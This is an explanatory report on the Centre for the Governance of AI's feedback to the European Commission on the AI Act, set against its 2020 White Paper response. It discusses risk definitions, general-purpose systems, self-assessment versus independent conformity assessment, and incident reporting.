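# GovAI's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

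## The draft AI Act, the call for feedback and GovAI's filing

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal (the draft Act) on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted an amended text in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act). The Commission invited comments on the draft in the spring and summer of 2021, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford, reportedly responded. In June 2020, GovAI had also responded to a consultation on the Commission's White Paper, which set out the Commission's options before it drafted any law.

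### What the Commission proposed

The draft Act is easiest to understand as product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of its wording to a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "user" is the organisation that runs the system, such as an employer or a hospital, rather than the person affected by it. Before selling a system, the provider must show that it meets the legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities monitor the system, as they do toys and machinery. The draft applies to providers selling into the EU wherever they are based, to users inside the EU, and to providers and users abroad if the system's output is used in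 the EU. It excludes systems built or used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 3 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one of the techniques listed in Annex I and that could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Annex I listed machine learning, including deep learning; logic-based and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update this list without repeating the full legislative process by adopting a delegated act, a measure it takes under powers that a law gives it.

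The draft's definition of AI is so broad that, on a plain reading, it covers an old-fashioned scoring formula fitted by regression. In comments included in the Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Danish government objected that the definition covered ordinary statistical systems in use for decades, and asked for wording that required some degree of autonomy.

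Most software inside the definition would still have had few or no new duties, because the duties depended on risk. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the web page announcing the draft, sorted uses of AI into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. (The memorandum at the front of the draft has three, since it runs the last two together. The duties are the same either way.)

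The draft Act banned unacceptable uses, either outright or with exceptions. Article 5 prohibited systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, where physical or psychological harm is likely, as well as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. It also barred the police from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public spaces, except to find particular victims of crime, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or track down suspects in serious cases. Limited-risk systems were subject to disclosure rules. For example, a chatbot's provider had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

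The bulk of the draft concerned high-risk systems, and a system could enter that class in two ways. One was through a product. If EU legislation already required an outside body to check a product such as a medical device, then an AI system that was itself the product, or served as its safety component, counted as high-risk. The other was through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation
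- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services, including public benefits, credit and emergency response
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Article 7 let the Commission add a use to Annex III if it fell within one of the eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights was at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission was to consider, among other things, how widely the system was used, whether it had already caused harm, whether the people affected could realistically opt out, how vulnerable they were in relation to the user, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. Adding a use outside the eight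 areas, however dangerous, would have required amending the law itself.

The entries in Annex III depended on a system's intended purpose, defined as the use that the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A product's classification therefore depended largely on how its provider described it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted this weakness in the ban on manipulation, since a vendor could sell a general-purpose system that customers reconfigure themselves, and few vendors would admit to a forbidden aim. The draft had no separate rules for general-purpose systems.

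Under the draft Act, a high-risk system had to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers had to consider the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but their testing did not need to go beyond what the system's intended purpose required.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers checked their own compliance with these requirements, a procedure the draft called internal control. The provider compared its quality management and technical documentation with the requirements, and nobody outside the company had to see the file before the product went on sale. Providers of biometric identification systems could assess themselves only if they had fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's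 request) or specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they had to go to a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out such assessments. AI in products like machinery, toys and medical devices went through the check already required under the product's own legislation, which now also covered the new requirements.

The draft left most enforcement to national authorities, which each member state would designate. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring these authorities together and issue advisory guidance. A company that used a prohibited practice or broke the data requirements could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving authorities false or misleading information.

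### A CV-screening tool under the draft

Suppose a software company trains a program on several employers' past hiring decisions and sells it to rank job applicants by their CVs. The program is an AI system because it uses machine learning, which Annex I lists, and produces a ranking, which is a kind of recommendation. Article 5 does not prohibit it, but it is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment systems, including those for "screening or filtering applications". Recruitment was the Commission's standard example of a high-risk use. *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gross, 2021), a slide presentation to national delegations, lists it with medical devices under the high-risk heading.

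The company now has to set up a risk management process and maintain it throughout the product's life. Its training data must be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, which is hard to achieve with records of past hiring. If the employers used to favour men, the program may learn to do the same, so the company has to examine the data for such bias. Where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, the draft allows it to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, subject to safeguards. The company must test the program before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. It must also write the technical documentation, build in logging, and design the program so that a person can oversee and overrule it.

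The company then does its own assessment, because employment is not one of the areas that could require a notified body. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, enters the program in a public EU database and starts selling it. If the company later modified the program substantially, it would have to assess it again, but changes it had planned and documented at the first assessment would not count.

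The employer who buys the program has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, monitor the program's performance, keep the logs and report serious incidents. If it also interviews candidates through a chatbot, they must know that it is a chatbot. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and order the program off the market. If the training data breaks the rules, the company faces the top band of fines. The draft gives rejected applicants no right to complain to the authority, leaving them with whatever protection existing data protection and equality law offers.

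The case is much harder if the company sells a general tool for sorting documents, never mentions recruitment, and an employer runs CVs through it. The company's intended purpose is then outside Annex III. Under Article 28, a user who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system became a provider, with all of a provider's duties, but this tool was not high-risk when the employer bought it. One could argue that the employer had put a new high-risk system into service under its own name. The draft did not explicitly settle the matter.

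### The call for feedback

On 26 April 2021, the Commission opened the draft to public comment through "Have your say", its website for feedback on EU laws in preparation. Anyone inside or outside the EU could respond, including companies, associations, universities and public authorities. Respondents wrote a short text and could attach a longer paper, and the Commission published what they sent.

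The closing date moved more than once. Cooley's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a law firm's notice from the first days of the consultation, gave it as 22 June, and other notices soon gave 28 June. The final date was 6 August, which also appears in the ICO's *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page from the British data protection regulator. The date probably moved because the Commission normally allows eight weeks for feedback on a proposal and keeps extending the period until the text is available in all the EU's official languages.

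By the close of the feedback period, the Commission had received 304 pieces of feedback, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues. The 2020 consultation on the White Paper had drawn 1,215 contributions, but it offered a questionnaire and took place when the main choices were still open. In 2021 respondents were commenting on a long legal text, and the most useful answers went through it article by article. One of these, a paper by researchers at Cambridge and Valencia on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), made separate recommendations on the list of high-risk uses and on the requirements for those uses.

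None of these responses bound the Commission, which had already adopted its proposal. Cooley reported that the Commission had promised to summarise the feedback and present it to the Parliament and the Council to inform their debate. Those two institutions could amend and adopt the draft, so a respondent who wanted a change had to persuade members of the Parliament or national governments. Filing feedback on the Commission's website was only one way of reaching them, but it left a public record.

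### GovAI and the 2021 filing

GovAI was founded in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute concerned with long-term risks to humanity. It left Oxford and became an independent organisation in 2021, by one account in June. The feedback period ran from late April to early August, so GovAI may have responded either before or after the move. It was still part of the institute when it sent its June 2020 response.

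Searches for GovAI's 2021 filing found responses from other organisations but not GovAI's, and GovAI's published review of 2021 does not list it. The omission is weak evidence that GovAI did not file, since a review of the year can easily leave out a short submission. Without the text, the filing's date, authors, length and recommendations are unknown. GovAI's 2020 response covers most of the draft Act's subjects, from the definition of AI to enforcement, but GovAI wrote it ten months before the Commission published the draft.

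## GovAI's views on definitions, risk tiers and general-purpose systems

Without the text of the 2021 filing, the best evidence of what GovAI wanted the law to cover is its 2020 response, *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. GovAI's annual report for 2020 credits the response to Stefan Torges, Markus Anderljung and the GovAI team. Roughly two of the response's nine pages deal with which AI applications the law should regulate. In them, GovAI accepted the Commission's general approach and suggested four changes. It asked the Commission to "clarify" its definition of risk and its treatment of applications used in several sectors and, more tentatively, to "consider" harm to public interests and the scale on which people use an application.

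### The definition of AI

The 2020 response has no section on how the law should define AI, although the question was open at the time. The European Commission wrote in its White Paper that a legal definition would have to be flexible enough for technical progress and precise enough for legal certainty, and it reprinted two earlier definitions. The Commission's own, from 2018, covered systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting with some autonomy. A longer one, by an expert group, covered systems that pursue a complex goal by perceiving their environment, reasoning about the data and choosing the best action, using either symbolic rules or a learned numerical model.

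The wording of the AI definition mattered most for older software. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study that accompanied the draft Act, called the definition of AI "highly contested" and noted that most AI systems still ran on rules written by programmers. A definition limited to machine learning would have excluded those systems. The draft Act instead stayed close to a 2019 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), added "content" to its list of outputs, and listed AI techniques in Annex I, including rule-based methods.

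It is unknown whether GovAI would have welcomed such a broad definition. Someone who wants the law to focus on high-risk uses might accept one, since most of the software it covers would have few new duties, but GovAI did not make that argument in 2020.

### The White Paper's two-part test

The White Paper divided AI applications into high-risk ones, which would have to meet new requirements, and all others, which would remain subject only to existing law. An application normally had to meet two criteria to count as high-risk.

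The first criterion was the sector. The law would list every sector where "significant risks can be expected to occur", and the authorities would review the list periodically. The European Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. The second criterion was that an application in a listed sector also had to be used in such a way that "significant risks are likely to arise". A hospital's appointment scheduling system would meet the first criterion but normally fail the second, because a flaw in it would not be serious enough to justify legislation. The Commission proposed judging a use by its effect on the people or companies concerned, for example whether it changed their legal rights, could injure or kill them, or was something they could not reasonably avoid.

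The exceptions were recruitment tools, AI affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), which would all be high-risk in any sector.

GovAI supported this scheme, calling the two criteria "reasonable" and the exceptions "sensible". It argued that considering both sector and use keeps the requirements proportionate to the risk. In its own response that June, SHERPA, a research project on the ethics of AI, expressed concern about the proposed method of identifying high-risk applications. GovAI did not ask for more than two tiers, though in a footnote about self-assessment it mentioned what might follow from a "more fine-grained" classification.

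The Commission dropped the sector criterion before it published the draft Act. Annex III of the draft instead lists particular high-risk uses, including recruitment, which the White Paper had treated as an exception to that criterion. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, welcomed the decision to regulate high-risk uses rather than entire sectors (CIPL 2021). Sectors still mattered, because the Commission could add new uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III. The draft would also ban some uses, a category that GovAI had not discussed in 2020.

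GovAI had endorsed a sector test that the Commission abandoned within a year. Of GovAI's four suggestions, only the complaint about multi-sector applications depended on that test, and the underlying problem remained after the Commission dropped the test. Any classification needs a definition of risk and a decision about whether social harm and scale count.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

GovAI first objected to the words "expected" and "likely". Risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and GovAI quoted a definition to that effect from the Commission's own 2015 general risk assessment methodology. A test based only on likelihood will miss catastrophes, which are usually unlikely. GovAI's example was AI in a nuclear power plant. An accident there is unlikely, but a single one would do enormous damage, so GovAI thought the application should count as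 high-risk.

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose an electricity supplier uses one AI system to forecast demand and another to help control a reactor:

| | Demand forecasting | Reactor control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious failure in a year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm if it fails | €2 million | €100 billion |
| Average harm per year | €1 million | €10 million |
| Is a failure likely in a given year? | As likely as not | No |

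If the law ranks the two systems only by how likely they are to cause harm, the forecasting software is riskier. If it multiplies probability by severity, the reactor software is ten times riskier. Even over thirty years, the chance of an accident at this one plant is only about 0.3%. But if a hundred reactors run the same software for thirty years, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 26%.

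GovAI asked for risk to be "a function of" likelihood and severity. It did not insist on multiplying the two, so a regulator could also give extra weight to very large disasters.

The Commission could have replied that GovAI was reading its wording too literally. An improbable accident can still be a risk, and the White Paper named energy as a high-risk sector and "risk of injury, death" as a reason to regulate a use. On that reading, the reactor software would have been high-risk anyway. GovAI's criticism of the drafting was still fair, since a company that wanted to avoid the rules could have used the word "likely" to argue that they didn't apply.

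The draft Act largely met this point. Article 7 required the Commission to compare the severity and probability of a new use's harms with those of the uses already listed. A safety component in the supply of electricity was high-risk under Annex III, with no need to show that an accident was likely. The draft had no general definition of risk, but the final Act has one. According to *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a paper on testing language models against the law, the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This is almost exactly what GovAI had asked for, but it is poor evidence of GovAI's influence, because the formula was already standard and GovAI had taken it from the Commission.

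### Applications in several sectors and systems with general capabilities

GovAI thought the two-part test suited narrow applications in a single sector. It was unsure how the test would deal with applications used in many sectors, such as AI-based cybersecurity software, or those with general capabilities, such as personal assistants. The White Paper resolved this only for biometric identification and recruitment, which it always treated as high-risk. GovAI warned that other multi-sector systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny", even though they pose more risks than applications in one sector.

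People may ask an assistant sold to the general public about their medication, tax returns and holidays. If the assistant's sector is the market it is sold in, consumer software, it does not meet the first criterion unless that sector is on the list, and the rules do not apply to it however dangerous its medical advice may be. If its sector is wherever people use it, it is a healthcare application for only some of its users, and the developer cannot know in advance which requirements it has to meet. If one use in a listed sector makes the whole product high-risk, the rules would cover a lot of harmless software. The Commission had not said which of these it meant, and GovAI asked it to clarify but did not recommend an answer.

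GovAI did not argue at length for its claim that general-purpose systems pose more risks. The claim is more convincing as a comparison between similar systems, one of which has more uses. A system used in five sectors can cause harm in all five, and the same flaw may appear in all of them at once. But not every general-purpose system is riskier than every narrow one. For example, a general assistant that people mostly use to set timers is less dangerous than a program that only calculates radiation doses.

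In a footnote, GovAI conceded that such systems were not necessarily common in 2020 but expected them to become more so. It cited GPT-3, AlphaZero and Agent57 as signs that AI algorithms were becoming more general. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model, weeks earlier. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had developed AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, and Agent57, which beat a standard human benchmark on 57 Atari games.

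The three examples are general in different ways. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each board game and Agent57 separately for each Atari game, so the learning method was general. GPT-3 was a single trained model that could translate, summarise or answer questions depending on the text a user typed in. GPT-3 is much the best example for a law about products, because its developer could sell one system without deciding how people would use it. GovAI correctly expected commercial systems to develop in the same way.

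GovAI's question about sectors became moot when the Commission dropped the sector test, but general capabilities still posed a problem. A provider could now avoid the high-risk rules by naming no high-risk purpose, much as the assistant could have avoided them by belonging to no listed sector. The Commission knew that AI is versatile. It called AI "an emerging general-purpose technology" in the impact assessment, and in the draft's second recital it gave the ease of deploying AI systems in many sectors as a reason for a single European law. But it treated versatility as a feature of AI as a whole, and wrote the rules as if each system had a definite purpose.

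The draft Act did not address GovAI's concern about general-purpose systems. The Slovenian presidency of the Council made the first attempt to fill this gap in late 2021, when it proposed an article placing such systems outside the Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *EMEA AI Legislative and Regulatory Roundup 2021 and Forecast 2022* (2022). The article would have provided the clarity GovAI wanted, but it would also have let these systems escape scrutiny, as GovAI feared.

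### Harm to public interests

The Commission wrote early in the White Paper that AI's effects should be considered "from the perspective of society as a whole". GovAI pointed out that the proposed test did not do this. As GovAI understood it, the test covered only harm to people, companies and other legal entities, but some applications could damage public interests without clearly harming any one of them.

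GovAI gave the example of social media recommendation algorithms. Such an algorithm might weaken democracy by making political debate more hostile or less truthful, even if each user saw only a few more bad posts than before and none was injured or lost a legal right. GovAI again cited the Commission's 2015 methodology, which allowed for "subjects" of protection beyond consumers, including the public interests that EU product legislation covers.

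GovAI was cautious about its own example, advising the Commission "to proceed carefully" because influence and harm are hard to attribute in this field. It noted that many media reports had accused YouTube's algorithm of recommending increasingly radical content, but said the accusation had "not held up on closer inspection". Its source was *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), in which Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that YouTube's recommendations tended to steer viewers away from radical channels. GovAI's wording was too strong for one study, particularly as Ledwich and Zaitsev collected recommendations without logging in and so could not see what YouTube showed to users with a long viewing history. The doubt still supports GovAI's caution, because if researchers disagree about whether an algorithm radicalises people at all, a company cannot easily measure the effect before release and a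 regulator will struggle to prove it afterwards.

The draft Act mostly did not address this point. Its recitals mentioned harm to "public interests", but the examples given were health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 7 was limited to the same three. The list of high-risk systems did not include recommendation algorithms. One of its eight areas had "democratic processes" in its title, but the only entry there was for systems that assist judges. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) also raised the omission in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, asking for an evaluation of broader societal harms. According to *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), the final AI Act takes account of negative effects on "the society as a whole" for the most capable general-purpose models, but that rule was not written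 with social media feeds in mind.

### Scale of use

In the White Paper, the Commission proposed assessing "the level of risk of a given use". GovAI replied that the overall risk of an application also depends on how many people use it and how often. Other things being equal, it wanted more scrutiny of an application that deals with millions of Europeans every day than of one that deals with hundreds once a week.

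Suppose, again with invented figures, that two applications each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm per use. Two million people use the first once a day, so it causes an average of 14 serious harms a week. Three hundred people use the second once a week, so it causes one about every 64 years on average. An assessment of a single use would give both applications the same score.

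GovAI added that taking scale into account could lighten the burden on small and medium-sized businesses. This applies only to those with few users, and a company with five employees can sell an app to millions of people. Scale is also a weaker reason to remove scrutiny than to add it. A person wrongly refused a benefit by a little-used program loses as much as one refused by a popular program, so it is hard to justify giving the first person less protection under a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

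A threshold based on the number of users would be hard to apply, because a provider has to classify its product before selling it, when it does not know how many customers it will have. If the high-risk rules applied from one million users, a company that expected 50,000 might skip the checks on its training data and write little documentation, then have three million users two years later. An authority could reclassify the product, but the company might no longer be able to reconstruct how it selected the data, and the public would already have been using an unchecked product. Companies would also have an incentive to forecast low. The forecast is even harder for a general-purpose system, because the provider has to guess how people will use it as well as how many will.

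GovAI acknowledged that scale can be hard to determine, but observed that risk assessors already have to estimate the probability of accidents, which is similarly hard. It thought that reasonable estimates were possible and that regulators could adjust them as they learned more about "specific technologies". The comparison is fair, and once a product is on sale, its users are much easier to count than its potential accidents. But this does not solve the problem of timing for an individual product. GovAI's proposal works better for categories of application, such as CV-screening tools, because regulators can see how widely employers already use them.

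The draft Act adopted roughly that version. It followed GovAI's suggestion for the Annex III list, since breadth of use was one of the Article 7 criteria for adding a use. The European Commission also cited scale in arguing for restrictions on live facial recognition by the police, which it wrote could affect the private life of "a large part of the population". But the draft did not apply the suggestion to individual products. Once a use was on the list, the number of users made no difference, so a CV-screening program with ten customers had the same duties as one with ten thousand.

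For general-purpose models, the AI Act partly avoids the need for a forecast. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations), a provision quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). A developer can calculate that number before release, but it doesn't directly measure how many people will use the model.

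## GovAI's views on conformity assessment and enforcement

In June 2020, GovAI argued that someone other than the developer should check every high-risk application before it went on sale. The draft Act let most developers of these applications do the check themselves. GovAI gave its reasons before the draft was published, but several of them apply to it.

### Independent assessment and self-assessment

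GovAI wrote that self-assessment "would not be sufficient or fair", explaining briefly that the high-risk class included potentially catastrophic applications and that self-assessment would burden small and medium-sized businesses.

The argument from catastrophe is presumably that penalties can come too late. A company that has spent two years on a product wants to sell it, and will tend to read a vague requirement in its own favour. If the product can do only modest harm, an authority can correct the mistake later with a fine or a recall, but a fine is not much use after an accident at a power station.

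The argument about small businesses is less obvious, since an outside assessor charges a fee. GovAI may have been thinking of the time it takes to learn the rules. If learning them takes 60 working days and applying them to one product takes 20, a company with a single product spends 80 days assessing itself. A company with 30 products spends 660 days, or 22 per product. An independent assessor with 30 single-product clients also needs 22 days per product, so its clients share the cost of learning the rules. The saving is smaller in practice, because each company still has to understand the rules well enough to build a product that passes.

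The European Commission also worried about the burden on business, but it concluded that internal checks, backed by strong enforcement after sale, were reasonable at such an early stage, when expertise in auditing AI was only starting to accumulate. In the memorandum at the front of the draft, it wrote that this approach would minimise the burden on companies and on notified bodies, whose capacity would have to grow over time. More than half of the White Paper respondents who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards, though GovAI was not among them. The think tank CIPL was happy with the outcome. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission's Consultation on the Draft AI Act* (2021) lists reliance on self-assessment among the CIPL recommendations that the draft incorporated.

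GovAI qualified its objection in a footnote, saying that self-assessment "might be appropriate for some tiers" if the risk classification were finer. Under the White Paper's two classes, reactor software and a recruitment tool would have had to follow the same procedure. The draft added tiers above and below the high-risk class but kept that class whole, with one set of requirements. The method of assessment varied within it, with outside checks for dangerous products such as medical devices and self-assessment for software that mainly threatens people's rights. One could call that a finer classification in GovAI's sense.

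This reading does not fit critical infrastructure well. Annex III would probably have covered reactor-control software, so the provider could have assessed it without a third party. Nuclear regulators would have had their own rules for the plant, but the draft Act required no outside check on the kind of application GovAI had given as its example of catastrophic risk. GovAI's 2020 reasoning counts against self-assessment for such software. The footnote leaves the question open for recruitment or education software, and the 2020 text alone cannot show whether GovAI would have objected to the draft.

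GovAI did not say who the independent assessors should be. Under EU product law they are usually notified bodies, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that these would matter much. Most are private certification firms, the provider chooses which one to use, and little is known about their work, partly because they often outsource it. The draft set out a detailed system of notified bodies for AI but gave them almost nothing to do. Even biometric identification would need them only until harmonised standards existed, and the Commission hoped to have those ready before the law applied, so these bodies might never be needed. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency examines the product itself before approving it. Assessors in either arrangement could be called independent, but a firm that depends on the provider for repeat business has a reason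 to be lenient that a public agency lacks.

Other academics shared GovAI's distrust of self-assessment and, unlike GovAI in 2020, had access to the draft. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks and for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts. Smuha (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that the draft gave providers too much discretion and put "undue faith" in conformity assessment and the CE mark. The objection about undue faith would also apply to an outside assessor with poor methods.

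### Testing methods and research

GovAI thought the methods for assessing AI systems were poor. It quoted a 2019 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that testing and verification were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Engineers can formally verify some traditional software by proving mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input. GovAI wrote that engineers could not yet do this for machine learning. This was a slight overstatement, since researchers had already proved narrow properties of small neural networks. But nobody could prove that a CV-screening program treats applicants fairly, if only because nobody can completely specify fair treatment.

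Without a proof, an assessor has to rely on samples. If a system passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, the assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, the assessor needs about three million tests without a failure. Both results hold only if the tests resemble real use.

An outside assessor has less motive than the company to overlook a failure, but failures are just as hard to find, and the rare catastrophic ones that worried GovAI are the hardest. The assessor can still check whether the company ran the tests it says it ran, whether the training data match their description, and whether anyone considered an obvious misuse.

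The Commission and GovAI agreed that assessment was immature. The Commission proposed starting with internal checks, while GovAI wanted to require independent assessment and fund better methods through the EU's research programmes and support for test centres. GovAI did not say how assessors should manage until the research produced results. The Commission's plan had a similar gap, because assessors gain expertise by assessing and internal checks would give independent assessors less practice. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that notified bodies also explain rules to companies and report problems to regulators, which they cannot do if nobody has to use them.

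GovAI also wanted the EU to fund research on interpretability, the study of why a machine-learning system produces a given output. Better methods would help developers and assessors predict a system's behaviour before release, and help an injured person show in court that the system caused the harm. GovAI noted that researchers did not agree on what interpretability meant or how to measure it, and asked for definitions and benchmarks. It also wanted funding for social science research on the effects of AI and how to govern it, which would guide the authorities and later changes to the law.

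The European Commission sounded more confident in 2021, when it described the draft's requirements as already "state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". That may well have been true of record-keeping and documentation, but a company can follow the best available testing practice and still not know how often its product will fail.

### Two added requirements

GovAI agreed with "the spirit" of the White Paper's requirements and suggested two more. One was for AI applications in tightly coupled systems, where each part reacts to the others so quickly that a problem can spread before anyone intervenes. In these systems, applications that each behave sensibly may still produce a harmful result together.

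GovAI's example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a program sells shares whenever the price falls by 1%, and its sale lowers the price by another 0.2%. Tested alone, it sells once and stops. If ten firms run the same program, a 1% fall makes all ten sell, which lowers the price by another 2% and triggers more sales.

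Prices recovered quickly after the 2010 flash crash. GovAI attributed this partly to the "circuit breakers" that American regulators had required since the crash of 1987, which halt trading after a steep fall, but the market-wide breakers did not trip that day. A separate mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards. A pause still helped, and GovAI worried that in fields such as defence and cybersecurity there might be no pause and no way to reverse the damage.

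GovAI proposed testing such applications in conditions that "mirror the tight coupling" of their real environment, and claimed only that this would prevent harm "to some extent". Article 15 of the draft Act partly covered this by requiring high-risk systems to withstand errors arising from their interaction with people or other systems. But it did not require joint testing, and trading algorithms and cybersecurity tools were not on the high-risk list. Joint testing is also difficult for a single provider, which has no access to its competitors' software. The exchange, not any trading program, triggered the pause in Chicago, which suggests that whoever runs the shared system is better placed to handle some of these risks.

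GovAI's other suggestion was that developers disclose their basic business model and sources of revenue, and perhaps label advertisements and sponsored results, to address conflicts of interest between an AI application and its users. People who ask assistants and search engines for advice may assume that it is meant to serve them. But the developer may earn more by giving worse advice, for instance by having its assistant recommend the company's own product when a better one exists, and users can rarely detect this.

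Labels are more useful than general disclosures. If someone asks an assistant for a hotel, a label on the sponsored hotel reveals whether a commission affected the answer, while a general statement that the company earns commissions does not. GovAI did not say whether the duty would apply only to high-risk applications. A duty limited to these applications would exclude most of the assistants and social media feeds that GovAI had in mind.

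The draft's disclosure rules covered chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, but not conflicts of interest. A chatbot that users knew to be a machine could still recommend its owner's products without disclosing the connection. The Commission thought existing consumer protection, data protection and digital services law could deal with manipulative practices that the draft did not ban.

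### Checks after sale and review of the law

GovAI considered checks after sale particularly important for systems that continue to learn. If a company retrains its product every week, the version that passed the assessment may no longer be in use six months later. The draft required providers to monitor their products in use but exempted planned changes from a new assessment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected many machine-learning systems to qualify for this exemption and questioned whether they should. Self-assessment makes the exemption even more generous, because the company both sets the limits of future changes and approves them.

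GovAI also proposed a shared database of AI incidents, which it defined as undesired or unexpected behaviour that is harmful or potentially harmful. Authorities and independent testing centres would use it to learn how systems commonly fail, and the Commission would use it to adjust the law. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other organisations, had already launched such a database. Businesses might not want to report their own failures, so GovAI suggested protecting their anonymity and either making reports compulsory or paying developers, users or third parties for them.

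The draft contained a database and a duty to report incidents, but did not combine them:

| | GovAI's incident database (2020) | Draft Act's product database | Draft Act's incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Behaviour that caused harm or could have | Stand-alone high-risk systems on the market | Serious incidents, and malfunctions that breach fundamental rights obligations |
| Who supplies them | Developers, users or third parties | Providers | Providers |
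| Who would use them | Authorities, testing centres and the Commission | Authorities and the public | Authorities, which pass information to the Commission |

GovAI's definition of an incident includes near misses, which the draft did not always require providers to report to the authorities. For example, an employer might notice that its CV-screening program has put every applicant with a career break at the bottom, and correct the ranking before rejecting anyone. Other employers could learn from this incident. Under the draft, the employer had to tell the program's provider about the malfunction, but the provider had to tell the authorities only if it concluded that the product posed a risk or broke the rules.

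GovAI modelled the database on the European Medicines Agency's central electronic repository of the safety reports that pharmaceutical companies submit periodically. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, monitoring rules like the draft's also came into EU product law from the monitoring of medicines. Drug companies file their periodic reports whether or not anything has gone wrong, so filing one is not an admission of failure. The draft, by contrast, required incident reports after failures, which gives a company a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly. The anonymity GovAI proposed would weaken that incentive, but it would also make the reports less useful for punishing anyone. GovAI also suggested exploring an international version of the database, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear plants.

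GovAI asked for "frequent and timely evaluations" of the law and trusted the European Commission to arrange them. The Commission promised in its memorandum to publish a review five years after the rules began to apply. Article 84 of the draft set a faster timetable, with a first review after three years, further reviews every four years, and a yearly check of the high-risk list. The rules were expected to apply from 2024 or 2025, so even the faster timetable put the first full review in 2027 or 2028, which is slow for a field that GovAI called "rapidly evolving".

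### Authorities and the people affected

In 2020, GovAI focused on whether regulators would have the tools and knowledge to find problems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether regulators would have enough staff and whether anyone could make them act.

The Commission estimated that enforcement would need 1 to 25 additional full-time staff in each member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic", noting that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of staff each. The draft would also have given market surveillance authorities, which are used to inspecting products, the unfamiliar work of looking for deepfakes on social networks and scrutinising the software behind welfare systems. Unlike data protection authorities, they did not have to be independent of the government, which would be running some of that software.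 Dambly and Beelen (2022), in *Europe: Analysis of the Proposal for an AI Regulation*, added that the draft had no single point of contact for cross-border cases, and suggested that national authorities share supervision with a European one.

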